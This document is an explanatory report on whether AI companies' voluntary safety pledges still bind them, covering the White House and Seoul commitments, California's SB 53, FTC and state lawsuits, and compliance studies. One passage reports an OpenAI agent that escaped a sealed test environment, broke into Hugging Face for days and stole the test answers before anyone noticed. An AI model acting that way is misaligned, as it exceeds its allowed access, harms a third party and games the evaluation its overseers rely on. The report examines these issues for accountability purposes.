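Neither Gallagher nor Axios reports another signatory deleting the White House commitments from its website or newly reaffirming them, though other companies may have done either without attracting attention. The three clear answers to FedScoop came before Trump took office, so Anthropic, the company accused of dropping the pledges, is the only one with a documented reaffirmation since then.

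The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index of AI companies' safety practices provides more evidence that other companies weakened their safety frameworks. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and several of the reviewers share its views, so the grades deserve some caution. The finding about pauses is easier to trust because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework. It also fits Williams and Freund's fear that other companies would follow Anthropic, but it does not show that Anthropic influenced them.

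Some companies left the wording alone and argued that it did not apply. Gallagher describes three such cases:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its hacking abilities as "High". Under the company's framework, the Midas Project argues, that rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
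- Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode the same month, and its score on one reasoning test rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the tests of the older model still applied, and later that Google had done additional ones.
- xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. In it, the company ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.

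OpenAI and Google could argue about unclear wording or an unannounced model, but xAI had set a numerical target, and its model missed it by more than twenty points.

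## Whether the pledges still bind the companies

Whether the pledges still bind the companies depends on the pledges' wording, the law, and what the companies have done since making them. A pledge can remain in force, and a company can keep following it, even if no one can enforce it.

### Whether the White House commitments have expired

By their wording, the companies' voluntary commitments end only with regulations on "substantially the same issues", so a change of president or the revocation of an executive order does not end them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also treats the commitments as having survived the end of Biden's order. After the 2024 election, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that Trump would not honour the commitments in full, but it was the companies that had made them.

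The new US government kept open the office that received information from AI companies. Closing it would have made the companies' promise to share information with the government pointless. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed the office, formerly the AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among the outside bodies that test its models.

The case that new laws ended the commitments is stronger. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, but California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and also covers incident reporting and whistleblowers. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers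 must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

A company that wanted to drop the White House commitments could argue that these duties cover the core ones, which are testing, security, public reports and sharing information with government. The condition for ending the commitments does not specify that the regulation must be federal.

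The argument fails for much of the list, though. SB 53, formally California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Discrimination by a hiring tool falls well below that threshold. The law has no equivalent of the promises on watermarks, on research into bias and privacy, or on society's great challenges. Its framework duty also applies only to large developers of frontier models, while the White House signatories include Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce.

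New York's RAISE Act is a similar law, but it is not due to take effect until January 2027, so it cannot have ended any of the pledges yet.

The EU AI Act covers more of the companies' promises than SB 53 does, but its jurisdiction makes it a weaker candidate for replacing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act creates legal obligations for providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Act also has rules on labelling AI-generated content, which SB 53 lacks. But the companies made their promises to an American president whose officials wanted Congress to legislate, so it would be odd if an EU law released them from promises about how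 they treat people in the United States.

If the end condition applies to each pledge separately, a law replaces only the promises it covers. SB 53 would then have replaced part of the promises on testing, weights and public reports for the biggest developers, and the rest would still be in force. If the condition instead applies to the commitments as a whole, a law that covers about half of them hardly covers "substantially the same issues", and all eight remain in force. On either reading, most of the companies' 2023 promises still apply by their own terms. The Seoul commitments have no end condition, so none of these laws could have ended them.

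### How a broken pledge could reach a court

Days after the first companies signed, a law firm pointed out that the government already had a way to enforce the White House commitments. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat a broken pledge as deception. Under the FTC Act, according to the law firm Reed Smith, deception means a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A case would have to establish four things:

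1. The company made the promise to consumers. Executives affirmed the commitments at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI discussed or repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act on a promise in a blog post or a public forum as well as one in the terms of service.
2. A reasonable consumer would have taken it to mean something definite. The FTC goes by the overall impression, so a company cannot rely entirely on careful wording.
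3. The company did not do what it had led people to expect.
4. The promise was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people chose to buy or use.

The FTC has used this power on voluntary pledges before. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency telling AI firms to keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

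The precedents do not fit perfectly, because the companies in the privacy cases had claimed to be complying already, whereas the AI companies stated what they intended to do. Kelley Drye conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" give the companies leeway, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested the agency's reasoning. But it thought the promises to test models and to report their limits were definite enough to act on. The fourth step looks harder to meet for some of the other promises, since few people are likely to have chosen a chatbot for its maker's promise to protect the model's weights.

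A company also takes a greater legal risk by saying it currently keeps its pledges than by saying nothing, because a statement about present conduct is easier to prove false. This gave the signatories a reason unrelated to Trump to be vague with FedScoop.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over either set of pledges. Under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, it has taken a lighter approach to AI and concentrates on false claims about what products can do, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. The agency might still take an interest in a company that lied about its safety tests, but probably not in one that quietly stopped doing them.

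Contract law is a weaker basis for enforcing the pledges. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange and to intend to be bound, but the companies signed a document labelled voluntary and the government gave them nothing definite in return. Even if a court found a contract, the obvious plaintiff would be the federal government, which has shown no interest in suing. A related doctrine, promissory estoppel, can make a promise binding without an exchange, but the plaintiff must usually show a clear promise, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Few people, if any, are likely to have lost money by relying on a company's promise to research societal risks.

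State attorneys general have been much more active than the FTC, under consumer protection laws that Kelley Drye called virtually identical to the federal one. Several have sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida's in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Eight more states filed coordinated suits in October (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*). Texas followed later that month. It wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*), a power that neither set of pledges gave an outsider.

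California's suit comes closest to the subject of the pledges. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The agent got out and spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection law (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They did not mention the White House or Seoul commitments.

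California sued OpenAI in November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. This theory is close to Kelley Drye's, but it rests on a company's own assurances rather than its pledges to a government. If California wins, it will be easier to argue that a broken pledge on testing is also deceptive.

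### What SB 53 made compulsory

California's SB 53 binds companies more directly, because it makes following their own safety frameworks a legal duty. The enacted law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (California, 2025). The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the framework or about catastrophic risk, although the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

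Each company still decides most of what its framework promises and can change the framework later. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project summarised California's AI safety law as requiring a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He accused OpenAI of failing to do even that with GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, who had read the documents, rejected the company's defence that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

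OpenAI's defence points to a problem with the law. Stelling and colleagues write that it remains unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework. If ambiguity protects a company, publishing a vague framework is safer for it than publishing a precise one.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the Hugging Face attack also fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and OpenAI itself revealed it. The first page of California's November suit cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

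In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control over it, harmful manipulation, the protection of model weights and incident response. Anthropic has also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it.

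Separating the voluntary policy from the legal framework is a sensible way to keep ambitious goals from becoming legal liabilities, but it also limits what California can enforce. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, it has presumably not violated its legal framework, although a false statement about keeping the promise could still be illegal. Changing the voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped the promise to pause, does not by itself change the document the state can enforce.

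### What the companies had done by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues have done the most thorough check on the White House commitments. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models, and looked for public evidence from each of the sixteen companies up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

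The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

Results varied even more by pledge:

- On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which its own company scores rule out.)
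- On rewarding outsiders who report flaws it was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.
- On marking AI-generated sound and images it was 92%, but many companies earned their marks by not making such models. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the mark for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

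These figures measure what companies disclosed. Apart from the pledge on public reports, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a security team has good reason not to describe its defences. A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may therefore have protections it didn't disclose. The scoring was lenient elsewhere. Meta got the mark for protecting children because of its work with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse material. The scores also don't show whether companies did any of this because of the pledges.

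The study's evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it can serve as a baseline but cannot show whether companies relaxed afterwards. Nobody appears to have repeated it. In correspondence with the Brennan Center, Google sent an update organised by pledge on 17 January 2025. On 28 January, eight days after Trump revoked Biden's order, Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". Amazon, like Anthropic, therefore affirmed the pledges under Trump, although it did so in an email to researchers.

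### Who published a Seoul framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker just after that deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies had not fully complied, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. The grades are the opinion of a group that campaigns for stricter safety practices, but anyone can check whether a framework exists.

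Companies published more frameworks later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve from the twenty companies that had signed by then. Six companies had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection was nonetheless one of the few companies to tell FedScoop plainly that its White House commitments remained in place.

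A company can publish a framework that promises little. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the safety group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria set a deliberately high bar for a young industry, and it is fairer to compare the scores with what the companies have shown to be possible. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51%.

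The main weakness was how much discretion the companies kept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and several measured risk against what competitors were doing. All twelve scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. This was a failure on a central point, because the Seoul text had asked for thresholds at which risks would be intolerable.

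The researchers scored the documents, not the companies' behaviour, which can be worse. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version left them out. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision.

### Lapsed, still owed, or never worth much

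The leading developers' retreat from their promises to pause supports the view that the pledges have lapsed in practice. Axios interpreted the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute had predicted part of this, telling FedScoop that companies would face much less pressure to be open about training data and bias. There is good evidence that the Seoul promise to stop has lapsed, but much less evidence that the White House commitments have, because there is little to compare with the 2024 scores.

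The Midas Project treats the Seoul promises as obligations. Its programme manager, Jimmy Pham, said governments and civil society must stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they fail to keep. The wording of both sets of pledges supports this view. But the governments that received the pledges have mostly stopped asking about them, which makes it hard to find anyone to whom the companies must answer.

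Trivedi also thought the White House pledges were broad and not "game-changing commitments" in the first place. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of the privacy professionals' association, told FedScoop they were "only as good as the strength of the commitments on paper". The Wang study gives good support to this skepticism. Every company in it reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them, and the researchers suspect that the first signatories scored well because the pledges suited how they already worked.

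Some of the pledges did demand effort or sacrifice from the companies. Securing model weights against a capable attacker is expensive, and most signatories showed no sign of having done it. In Seoul, companies promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, and a company that kept this promise could lose its place in the market. Four of the leading developers have since weakened or dropped their own versions of the promise, which suggests that it constrained them.
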